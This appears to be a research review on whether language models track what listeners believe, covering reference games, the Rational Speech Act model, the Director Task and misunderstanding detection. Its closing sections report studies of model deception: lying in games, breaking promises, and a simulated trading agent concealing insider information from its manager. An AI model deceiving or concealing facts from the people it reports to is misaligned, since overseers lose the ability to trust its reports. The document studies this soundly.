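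Susan Brennan and Clark later called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners about how to see an object. In an experiment reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, two people matching pictures of baskets ended up calling one basket the "scary rodent". That name would be useless with a stranger, even one of the same age and education. A speaker who uses it relies on what this partner has already accepted.

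Ellen Isaacs and Clark found in 1987 that people also adjust to partners who know less than they do. Psychologists call this audience design. According to *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people do it even when they talk to a computer, but they sometimes describe things from their own point of view without allowing for information the listener lacks.

Such egocentric errors become more common under time pressure. In 1996 William Horton and Boaz Keysar had people describe objects to a listener, each time with a second object present that sometimes only the speaker could see. Speakers with time to plan were more likely to compare the two objects, for example by calling the object they were describing "small", if the listener could see both. When they had to speak quickly, this difference disappeared.

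Listeners make egocentric errors too. In Keysar's Director Task, a director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a grid, and some of its slots are blocked from the director's view. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) describes a director who asks for "the small candle" when the smallest candle is in a blocked slot. The director must mean another candle, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden one. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) retells another episode, in which the director asks for the tape, meaning a cassette, and the participant reaches for a roll of sticky tape that the director can't see.

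The participant in that episode could see that the slot was blocked. He had the right belief about the director's view but failed to use it. An egocentric error by a language model is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks a belief about the other person's view.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical model of a speaker who chooses words by their effect on a listener. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it step by step. It begins with a literal listener, who knows which objects each word is true of but does not think about the speaker. If a word fits several objects, he considers them equally likely. So if the word *w* is true of the target *t*, the probability that he picks the target is

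*L*(*t* | *w*) = 1 ÷ (the number of objects he can see that *w* is true of).

If *w* is not true of the target, the probability is zero. The speaker then chooses each word with a probability proportional to

exp(*α* × [ln *L*(*t* | *w*) − *cost*(*w*)]).

The cost stands for the effort of saying the word. The number *α* is the speaker's rationality. At 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows she chooses the best word more reliably. If every word has zero cost and *α* is 1, the expression reduces to *L*(*t* | *w*), so she chooses each word in proportion to how likely the listener is to pick the target on hearing it.

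Scontras and colleagues use a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Suppose the blue square is the target and the speaker may say only one word. "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so either word gives the listener an even chance, and the speaker says each half the time. Now suppose a screen hides the green square from the listener but not from the speaker. "Square" fits only one of the objects the listener can see, so it always works, while "blue" still works half the time. The speaker should say "square" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or 2/3.

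| Word | Listener picks the target, seeing all three | Speaker says it | Listener picks the target, green square hidden | Speaker says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| "circle" or "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A speaker who ignores the listener's view will still say "square" half the time. To rule out the possibility that the speaker simply prefers that word, researchers can hide the blue circle in other rounds. A speaker who accounts for the listener's view should then say "blue" 2/3 of the time.

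The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 is small, so it takes many rounds to detect. If a speaker said "square" in 20 of 30 rounds, that result would be only about five and a half times as likely from someone who considers the listener's view as from someone who ignores it. A more rational speaker would be easier to identify, because with *α* at 3 she would say "square" eight times out of nine.

The model also includes a listener who reasons about the speaker. If he can see all three objects and hears "blue", he works out that someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and he gives the blue square a probability of 60%. The speaker's reasoning about what a listener will believe corresponds to a second-order belief, so this listener's reasoning about such a speaker corresponds to a third-order one.

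A language model could fit the predicted pattern without modeling a listener or working out what one would pick. It might just drop every object that the prompt describes as hidden and describe the target as if the remaining objects were the only ones. It would then say "square" more often.

People don't always fit the simple version either. They often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would be enough. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues explain this in *When redundancy is useful* (2019) by letting words fit objects to different degrees. If "small" is a slightly uncertain guide to which pin is meant, adding "blue" makes the listener less likely to pick the wrong one. A speaker who uses extra words may therefore still be taking her listener into account.

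Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared the scores that Llama 3 8B gave to possible descriptions of an object with those of the Rational Speech Act model. The scores were somewhat positively correlated, but Jian and Siddharth did not think the correlation was enough to call Llama a pragmatic speaker. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

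Engineers can also build a listener into the system. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023), each artificial listener was trained on only one kind of picture, such as food or indoor scenes. The listeners picked the right image 83% of the time for their own kind and 19% of the time for the others, where guessing would give 17%. The speaker model had an added component that predicted whether a given listener would understand a planned description and revised the description if not. For example, it learned to describe a picture of food to an "indoor" listener by mentioning bookshelves. This improved the listeners' accuracy, but the researchers gave the speaker each listener's type, so it was designed to adapt its descriptions to a type.

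Training can fit a speaker to the wrong audience. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) compares several ways of rewarding a model for its descriptions. A speaker trained on the choices of a machine listener did well with that listener but less well with people. Speakers trained on estimates of where a listener would look gave shorter, less redundant descriptions that were also more ambiguous. Each speaker learned a general habit from its training, which may not suit the person it is talking to.

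### Knowing what someone sees and using it

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have also done the Director Task. They play the participant, so they have to interpret a director who sees less than they do. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tested nine of them on twelve scenes. Seven never chose the block the director meant, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it once, and Gemini 3.0 Pro chose it every time. But when asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right about 71% of the time on average.

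Most of the models could therefore work out the director's view but did not use it to interpret the request. *Asking What a Director Sees* cites an earlier test of nine models in which first asking about the director's view raised the average share of correct moves from 12% to 59%. But the question also indicates which fact matters.

Some of the errors may come from the instructions. In the human task, the procedure makes clear that only objects both people can see count. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* introduces a version in which the prompt explains when the director can see a block, but not which blocks the director's words refer to. A model that takes "the largest block" to mean the largest on the table might choose one hidden from the director without being wrong about what the director sees.

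Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found a similar gap when models played characters who knew less than the models did. Each of the 480 scenes had a second version that differed only in the fact hidden from the character, so Zhang could estimate how often a model would mention the right fact by guessing. Eleven models with publicly available weights used information from speech their character could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The difference was 67 points when the speech was in a language the character did not understand. Yet most of these models answered correctly when asked what the character had perceived.

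Five of the six commercial models Zhang tested rarely made this mistake. But changing the layout of the scene and the description of the character raised the rate in two of them from almost zero to 13 and 21 percent. A belief that guides speech should not depend so much on formatting. Letting the models think first seldom helped. Giving them only what the character had observed removed the problem, but it did so by taking away their extra knowledge, so it doesn't show that they can allow for someone else's ignorance.

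Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, went further by stating the characters' relevant beliefs in the prompt. In one scene, a window's handle is broken and a character asks, "Can you open the window?" If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, the question is probably a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know about it, and the listener knows that the speaker knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can be opened anyway. The model had to choose which of four things the listener would do.

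Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations with GPT-4o-mini, 40 for each of five arrangements of who knew what. The scenes included irony and indirect requests, suggestions, refusals and threats. In two of the arrangements, the prompt stated the characters' second-order beliefs, for example that Mark knows that Kyle knows about the window. The model often chose the wrong action in all five arrangements, and it did not do significantly better when the prompt stated these beliefs.

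The model failed to get from the characters' beliefs to an interpretation and from there to an action. It didn't have to infer the beliefs, because it had already been told them. However, GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and Lombardi and Lenci ran it in November 2024. Their simulation program also summarised events between steps and sometimes lost details, which affected the later part of the study, where the model had to describe the consequences of each action. Newer models might do much better, as Gemini did on the Director Task.

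### Playing again with the same partner

Repeated games are a better test of whether a model keeps track of a particular hearer, because the hearer's type stays the same while the common ground grows. Zeng and colleagues had a director describe pictures of 12 baskets in a set order to a matcher, who had the same 12 pictures and four others. The two could exchange as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds with the same baskets in different orders. GPT-5.2 played the director, the matcher, both or neither, and its prompt included everything the two had written so far.

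| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 (not significant) |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) | −129 (not significant) |

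Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more concise. GPT-5.2 was a good but wordy director in the first round. Pairs of models used about three times as many words as pairs of people, and a model playing the matcher would repeat a whole description where a person would write "got it". Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of building common ground.

The loss of accuracy is not the best evidence for this conclusion, because some of GPT-5.2's errors came from losing track of the task, not the partner. After the first round, it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or switched to the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues also turned its reasoning setting off so that it would reply quickly. When they turned it on for a few pairs of models, accuracy in the fourth round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without it. They ran each setting no more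 than twice, so this improvement is uncertain.

The wording of the descriptions is more informative. Pairs of models kept using long descriptions even with reasoning on. One possible explanation is that the director treats its partner as a stranger in every round, since long descriptions suit a stranger well. Another is that the director has little reason to be brief. In the Rational Speech Act model, a speaker shortens her descriptions to save effort, which may matter little to a language model. GPT-5.2 might therefore have given a long description even though it believed that its partner would understand a shorter one.

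That explanation works less well for the pairs with a human matcher. In the third and fourth rounds, GPT-5.2 increasingly replaced its earlier words with new ones, so a partner who had learned to connect one description with a basket had to interpret a different description of it. A speaker who remembered what her partner had accepted would have a good reason to keep the old words, however long or short they were. Some of the human matchers asked questions at first and then seemed to give up.

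*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found more learning. In its experiment, GPT-5 and students took turns describing tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. The students did not know whether their partner was a person. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, pairs of people and pairs of models both became more accurate and more consistent over 50 rounds, but mixed pairs did badly. Instructing the model to write short, humanlike descriptions did not solve the problem.

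Two copies of GPT-5 may succeed because they find the same descriptions natural. Each could then project its own knowledge onto its partner and usually be right. That assumption fails with a human partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) also finds that pairs of models can succeed at tangram games without forming conceptual pacts. Changing partners halfway through can help separate a pact from a shared habit, because a speaker should go back to a fuller description for the newcomer only if the shorter one depended on a pact.

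Models also have trouble following the pacts other people make about what to call things. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave seven vision-language models conversations in which people matched objects over several rounds. The models did not consistently improve as they read more rounds, though human overhearers in a similar experiment did. The models' difficulty may come partly from trouble recognising objects in pictures. They were also only overhearing, so the speakers were not choosing words to suit them or answering their questions.

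### Judging whether two people understand each other

A speaker needs to know whether her hearer has understood her. Two studies from June 2026 tested a related ability with the Map Task, a set of 128 conversations in which one person guides another along a route. The two have slightly different maps. The guide's map might show two parked vans and the follower's only one, so they can both talk about "the parked van" without realizing they mean different vans.

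Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, gave models part of a conversation with one expression marked and asked whether the two people currently understood it in the same way. They did this for 13,077 expressions. In 72% of cases, the people did understand the expression in the same way. In most of the others, they had not yet settled on a meaning, and in only 239 did they think of different landmarks. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B:

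| What the model had besides the conversation | Said they agreed | Correct when they agreed | Correct when not yet settled | Correct when they misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Both maps | 73% | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| The follower's map | 79% | 87% | 42% | 26% |
| Two blank images | 18% | 22% | 91% | 87% |

The maps made the model more accurate overall, mainly because it answered more often that the people agreed. With both maps it was right 74% of the time, hardly better than the 72% it would have scored by always answering that they agreed. Written descriptions of the maps had much the same effect as the images. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats what two people could share as already shared. A chatbot with this weakness might treat a word as understood because it appears on the form in front of the patient.

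Some other models behaved differently. Adding the maps made Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller Qwen model, answer less often that the people agreed, and the larger of two Gemma models rarely gave that answer under any condition. All five models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. They also judged a conversation they took no part in, which is harder than judging whether one's own partner has understood.

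In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) report that models detect misunderstandings better when given one person's map than when given both people's maps. They tested the models on 200 expressions from the same conversations. Half involved landmarks that appeared twice on one map, and in these cases the two people had misunderstood each other or the follower had not identified the landmark. GPT-5 scored 0.94 with the guide's map and about 0.25 with both, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Qwen3.6 and Llama 4 Scout showed the same pattern.

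But the models were answering different questions. They had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark when given both maps, and whether the expression was ambiguous on the guide's map when given that one. A model can answer the second question by counting the vans, without considering what the follower thinks. The large difference in scores may therefore show only that counting landmarks is easier than comparing two people's interpretations.

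A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues avoids part of this problem. A model worked out what the expression referred to on each map separately, and the researchers counted a possible misunderstanding whenever the two answers differed. This method flagged a problem before each of the 13 misunderstandings that the people later repaired. When the models had both maps at once, Gemma 4 caught 5 of the 13 and GPT-5 caught 12, so GPT-5 improved by only one case. The measure also does not penalise false alarms, so a method that flagged every expression would have caught all 13 too. And because the researchers compared the answers, the models never had to keep the two views apart themselves.

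The method still resembles something a careful speaker could do. Before sending her message, the doctor could read it once with her own knowledge and once as if she knew only what the patient knows, and look for places where the two readings differ.

### Explanations for a stated reader

Users often ask a chatbot to explain something and say how much the reader knows. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The explanations for more educated readers were longer and used more complex words, but the overall reading levels for the three groups often overlapped. The study suggests that naming the audience in the prompt may not be enough to fit an explanation to its reader.

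*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that when models explained recommendations, they avoided jargon for lay users and mentioned algorithms and knowledge graphs to users who knew about recommender systems. But giving the model information about the recommender system affected the explanations' readability more than specifying the user's expertise did. Apparently, technical material in the prompt can end up in an explanation whoever the reader is.

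In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 43,880 explanations from ten models and found that quality varied considerably with the model and the audience. After further training on good explanations, smaller models did better than larger ones.

The models could have succeeded in all three studies by matching their explanations to a type of reader. The prompts named a type, such as a high school student or a lay user, and the models' training data included many texts written for each. A stricter test would compare explanations for two readers of the same type, such as two high school students, only one of whom has read a wrong definition of the main term.

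Reading level is also a poor measure of understanding, since people can misread a sentence as simple as "Your nodes are positive". What readers do is a better measure. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had models write a broken robot's requests for help, which people then had to carry out in a computer game. In one task, players had to connect two parts. "Experts" saw the parts labelled with invented names, such as "Vornak", and "novices" saw them without labels.

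GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 24 requests, which 70 people followed in 560 trials. Experts succeeded 74% of the time and novices 58%. The gap was similar in an earlier round with requests written by people, where experts succeeded about 77% of the time and novices 60% on requests that both groups had received. The human writers had been told what their readers might lack but still left some of it out. In the task with the two parts, human requests that used only the parts' names worked for 7% of novices, while those that described the parts' appearance without naming them worked for 69%.

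Ekpo and colleagues gave the same requests to experts and novices, so their study cannot show whether the models would adapt to either group. If the models generally describe things by shape and colour, that would explain the novices' successes without any belief about a particular novice. The remaining gap shows that the requests did not give novices everything they needed.

The game would also be a good way to test whether models can predict how others will misread their text. A researcher could show a model its own request, ask which part a novice would pick up, and compare the answer with what novices did. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes a similar method. A model must give a clue to a position on a scale, such as one from cold to hot. It produces 32 candidate clues, and a model acting as the listener estimates how likely each clue is to lead to the right position. The method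 favours clues with high estimates.

If the clues chosen in this way work better than the model's first attempts, the model can predict how people will interpret a clue but doesn't fully use this ability when it writes. Matching the listener to a general type would explain good predictions in this game, because the listener is no one in particular. This explanation would be weaker if the predictions also changed correctly with what a particular listener had said earlier.

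### Asking instead of assuming

A speaker who is unsure what her partner knows can ask. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to do things that establish common ground, such as asking a follow-up question, and often presumed that common ground already existed. *It Depends* (2025) finds that when a question could refer to more than one thing, models often answer without asking which was meant, and that several models almost never asked or hedged.

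Writing for a typical reader would explain this. If most people who ask a question mean the same thing by it, a model that assumes that meaning will usually be right. Training may also encourage the habit. *It Depends* points out that models are rarely trained on follow-up questions, which need more than one turn. Further training made the models ask and hedge more, so their earlier failure to do so does not show that they can't recognise uncertainty.

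In the conversations that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, people seldom asked directly about ambiguous wording. A model sometimes did, for example by offering two interpretations of "the previous one". The type of reader would not explain that question, which depends on what had come up in the conversation. But the model could ask it after finding two possible referents in the text, without considering what the other person believed. If the model asked whether the person had seen something that the model had seen but the person might not have, that would be stronger evidence that it has beliefs about its audience.

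Asking questions also has to improve the result. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) had models cooperate in games where each had private information. Conversation often worked no better than having one model summarise what it knew and the other act on the summary. People were about as successful as the models, but they used fewer words and their conversations were more coherent. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), teams of models with unequal information also found it hard to coordinate, though they consistently did better when allowed to explore.

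A model can write a useful summary for partners in general without having a belief about its particular partner, so matching a type would explain the models' success with summaries. But it would not explain the behavior of a model that asked its partner the one question it needed answered, then left out of its next message everything the answer showed the partner already knew.

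## Tests in which the model must produce or anticipate another's belief

A model that describes a basket badly may have misjudged what its partner would understand, or it may be bad at describing baskets. Some tests avoid this ambiguity by not asking for a description. The model must instead arrange events so that someone forms a particular belief, or make a choice that succeeds only if it has anticipated what another player believes.

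### Arranging what someone will believe

In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves the marble and the model only has to say where Sally will look. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, put the model in Anne's place. It receives a list of goals about what people should believe and where things should be, and it moves people and objects between rooms to achieve them. In one example, Olivia has to believe that the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. Three steps are enough:

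1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see this, so she still thinks it is in the break room.

The characters go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. Some goals concern what one character believes about another's belief, so the model needs a third-order belief.

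Slater and colleagues placed each of 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one character had to end up with a false belief. Six models attempted every task, and 40 people attempted 15 each. The researchers also turned each task into a question-and-answer version, in which the models read a story where the goals had come true and answered questions about it. A model passed only if it got every question right.

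| | Only true beliefs, by acting | Some false beliefs, by acting | Some false beliefs, by answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people. The comparison is not quite fair to either the models or the people. People dragged pictures around a screen because they had done badly with a text version in a pilot. Only those who passed two practice tasks took part.

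Results from the two small Haiku models show why the false beliefs matter most. The models did about as well as GPT-5 when every belief had to be true, but when some had to be false, they succeeded once in 880 attempts between them. A model can often produce a true belief by putting a person and an object in the same room and leaving them there, even if it assumes that everyone knows whatever it knows. Producing a false belief is harder because the model has to control what someone misses.

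Slater and colleagues see the gap between true and false beliefs as a good sign for safety, because it suggests that models are better at honest than deceptive planning, but the gap was only eight percentage points for GPT-5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions correctly in more than 80% of the false-belief tasks but achieved the goals in fewer than half. Similarly, on the Director Task, most models could say what the director saw but did not use that information. GPT-5 had no such gap overall, but it often passed one version of a task and failed the other. It achieved the goals in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and failed to achieve them in 62 of the 338 whose questions it got right. Its two results matched in 69% of tasks, compared with the roughly 66% expected from two unrelated skills with the same pass rates.

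This gives little reason to think that a single understanding of the characters produced both GPT-5's answers and its plans. But the questions were about a ready-made story, not about GPT-5's own moves. The comparison would be better if GPT-5 had to predict what each character would believe after the moves it had chosen.

A planner could also succeed by keeping a list of where each person last saw each object, much as the program by You and colleagues looked up answers. Olivia never wonders why someone sent her to the cafeteria. Still, a model that uses such a list to leave her with an out-of-date belief is choosing its actions for their effect on what she thinks. No model does this when it answers questions about Sally.

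### Picking the same word without speaking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each player has to think about the other. Two copies of the same model each play a person with a profession. They see the same four words and win if they pick the same one, but they cannot communicate. They need what game theorists call a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both.

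In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best word depends on what each player knows.

If the tailor and the surgeon each know who the other is, "stitches" is the natural choice because both trades use the word. "Fabric" would favour the tailor and "scalpel" the surgeon, and neither player could be sure which the other would choose.

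Suppose only the tailor knows his partner's job. The surgeon doesn't know that she is playing with a tailor, so she has no reason to pick "fabric" or "stitches". But the prompt tells her that her partner knows she is a surgeon, so she can expect him to think of "scalpel" and pick it herself. The tailor should anticipate this and pick "scalpel" too, even though it is unrelated to his own trade.

If neither knows, a word from either trade is a gamble, and Rocca and colleagues expect both players to choose "bicycle".

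| Who knows the other's profession? | Best choice for both | Choices if each picks a word from their own trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | fabric, scalpel |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | fabric, scalpel |
| Neither | bicycle | fabric, scalpel |

When only the tailor knows, his choice is the informative one, because he has to allow for what the surgeon doesn't know. She can get the answer right without considering anyone else.

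Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such games. They used three prompts, which asked for an immediate answer, step-by-step reasoning, or reasoning about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time, whether both players knew each other's profession or only one did. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half the games when both knew, and in about 20–30% when only one did. Two players picking at random would both choose the expected word one time in sixteen, so these models did better than chance but were unreliable.

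When neither player knew, nearly all the models failed unless prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. Even with that prompt, most succeeded only 10–30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

The last result is hard to interpret because "bicycle" is not the only sensible choice. Both players see the same list, and "stitches" stands out as the one word that goes with two of the others. A pair that settled on it would win, though Rocca and colleagues would not count it as the expected result. They did not test people, so we don't know whether people would find "bicycle" obvious. The other 13 models were either lighter versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro or much smaller models, so the study is little evidence of how other leading models would do.

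Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the mistakes in models' written reasoning from losing games. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common mistakes were about what the other player knew. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, although the prompt said she did not, and picked "fabric". When neither player knew, models most often picked a word from their own trade as if it would be obvious to anyone. Many also ignored or misstated what their partner knew.

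Mistakes were rarer when both players knew, and these mistakes usually involved odd associations or invented rules, such as a rule that players should be original. In many losing games, models correctly described who knew what but still chose the wrong word. These figures come from a single model's judgements, which Rocca and colleagues did not formally check against people's.

### Winning without knowing what the opponent believes

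A good score in a game does not show that a player understands its opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. The opponents were programs, several of which compute an explicit prediction of the model's next choice. The researchers could read that prediction as a number and compare it with the model's stated estimate of it.

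A player can choose well with a poor forecast. If the hider has a 60% chance of going left, a seeker who estimates the chance at 51% and one who estimates it at 99% will both go left.

In one test, training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves raised its average score as seeker over 50 rounds from −13.5 to +2.3 against a program that models how other players learn. But after similar training, the model's reports of what its opponents expected were less accurate than if it had always said 50%.

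A model trained by reinforcement learning averaged +38.3 as seeker against a simple program that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. It averaged only +1.0 against the program that models how others learn, and −8.6 against GPT-5.4. It had probably learned to exploit the simple program's rule.

Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on recorded games. When it had only the history of moves, its reports of the program's expectation were typically off by about 16 percentage points. Always answering 50% would have been off by about 11 points, though this baseline is hard to beat because the expectations were rarely far from 50%. In a separate set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 made the best choice 36 times when it relied on its own report of the expectation and 52 times when the researchers gave it the correct one. Its choices were worse when they gave it the expectations in shuffled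 order, so it was using their content.

GPT-5.4 could therefore use a belief better than it could infer one. On the Director Task, using a belief was harder than inferring one, but there the model can see which blocks are hidden from the director. In hide-and-seek, it has to infer the opponent's expectations from the opponent's actions, much as a doctor has to judge from a patient's replies whether the patient has understood.

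### Deceiving when the task calls for it

In experiments on deception, the prompt often includes what the victim knows. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, asked models what they would do if a burglar wanted to know which of two rooms contained an expensive item. The prompt stated that only "you" knew which room it was and that you wanted to prevent the theft. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98% of cases. In a similar task with two boxes, it labeled the wrong box every time. GPT-3 and older models did little better than guessing.

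In a harder version, a friend warns you that the burglar expects a trick, so you should try a double bluff and point to the right room. GPT-4 did so in only 12% of cases with the rooms and 62% with the boxes, and ChatGPT in 6% and 3%. Guessing would have given 50%, so ChatGPT was not guessing, and it seems to have answered as though the burglar still trusted it. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, its scores rose to 70% and 73%, though it sometimes got the items' locations wrong.

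These results are from July 2023 and the models are long out of date, but the wording of the tasks would still be a problem with newer ones. As Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the prompt states what the burglar knows and supplies a goal that only deception can achieve. The model has to work out which action fits, but not what anyone believes or whether deceiving the burglar would be useful.

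Hagendorff also replaced the burglar with someone who only wanted to look at the item. GPT-4 then pointed to the wrong room in fewer than 1% of cases, though it still mislabelled the boxes in 23%. Adding a passage that encouraged ruthless strategies raised these rates to 60% and 91%. How often the model deceived thus depended heavily on the prompt.

Games with hidden roles have the same limitation, because their rules require some players to deceive the others. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one called Hoodwinked, in which killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers played by smaller models. In another, Werewolf, a system built around GPT-4 won as often in the deceptive role as humans did.

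### Deceiving without a request

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether models would deceive without any mention of deception. Taylor and Bergen published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In their main game, two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The model secretly chooses first, then sends the other player a message in its own words. Taylor and Bergen counted the message as deceptive if it announced the option the model had not chosen.

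They also ran two versions in which lying would be less useful. In one, the other player had already chosen before the model sent its message, so a lie could no longer affect the result. In the other, nobody won anything, whatever they chose. A third version kept the original rules but added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong". The table gives the number of deceptive messages out of 144.

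| Model | Main game | Other player has already chosen | Nothing to win | Reminder that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 41 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70b | 71 | 25 | 32 | 58 |

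The high deception rates are not impressive by themselves, because a model that announced A or B at random would name the wrong letter half the time, about as often as Llama 3 70b did in the main game. But five of the eight models deceived significantly less when the other player had already chosen, and random announcements would not depend on the order of play.

These five models therefore seem to have responded to whether their message could make a difference. That is harder to reconcile with Tiehen's view that language models cannot learn what causes what. It is weaker evidence that they considered what the other player would *believe*, because text written by people contains many bluffs before a decision and many honest reports after one, and a model could have picked up this pattern. A stricter test would let the other player see the model's choice before reading its message. The message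 would still come before the other player's decision, but a model that understood what a lie does would know that a lie could not work.

Deception also became rare when the same players met repeatedly. In a three-round version, GPT-4 Turbo deceived in 14 of 143 first rounds and no third rounds, and Claude Opus deceived in 24 of 144 first rounds and one third round. Pure self-interest does not obviously explain this, since a lie in the last round cannot damage later cooperation. But a player might expect a new lie to fail if the other player had discovered its earlier ones.

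All these models are from 2024 or earlier. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined newer ones in games where players make public promises that they can then break. It used another language model to score 20,428 broken promises by how clearly the promise-breaking model's written reasoning showed that it was aware of deceiving. For most models, most scores were low. The paper concludes that models usually break promises because they pick the move with the best payoff without reflecting on the promise.

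If that is right, even many broken promises are little evidence that a model has beliefs about its audience. Someone who promises to share a prize and later keeps the prize may never have tried to deceive anyone. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide, because the model could take account of another player's trust without mentioning it.

### Changing only what the victim knows

Shkolnikov ran an experiment designed to vary only the hearer's knowledge. It adapts a scenario by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trader that receives secret information about a merger and trades on it. Someone then asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, Alpha's manager, Amy, knows only what Alpha reports about the trade. In the other, she has already seen the message with the secret information, so a denial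 could not fool her.

Shkolnikov measured how strongly two models with public weights preferred the false answer before they answered. The preference for concealment was higher when Amy did not already know than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points for Qwen 3.6 27B. Concealment brought no financial gain in this comparison.

These averages combine results that varied greatly with the wording of the question. With positively framed questions, the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negatively framed ones they were only 8 and 1. If the models concealed the information because Amy would believe them, the framing of the question should have mattered much less.

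Part of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. The sentence saying that Amy knows repeats that Alpha received the news before it was public. Repeating the true answer just before the question could make a model more likely to give it, regardless of who knew it. Researchers could test this by saying instead that a colleague who will never read the report has seen the message. The prompt would then contain the same reminder, but Amy would still not know.

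Shkolnikov's other results make the models look less strategic. Telling Alpha to maximise returns made both models conceal more when concealment protected the profits, as one would expect, but also slightly more when it would lose them. This comparison was exploratory, partly because checks suggested that the models had not always understood what they would lose by concealing.

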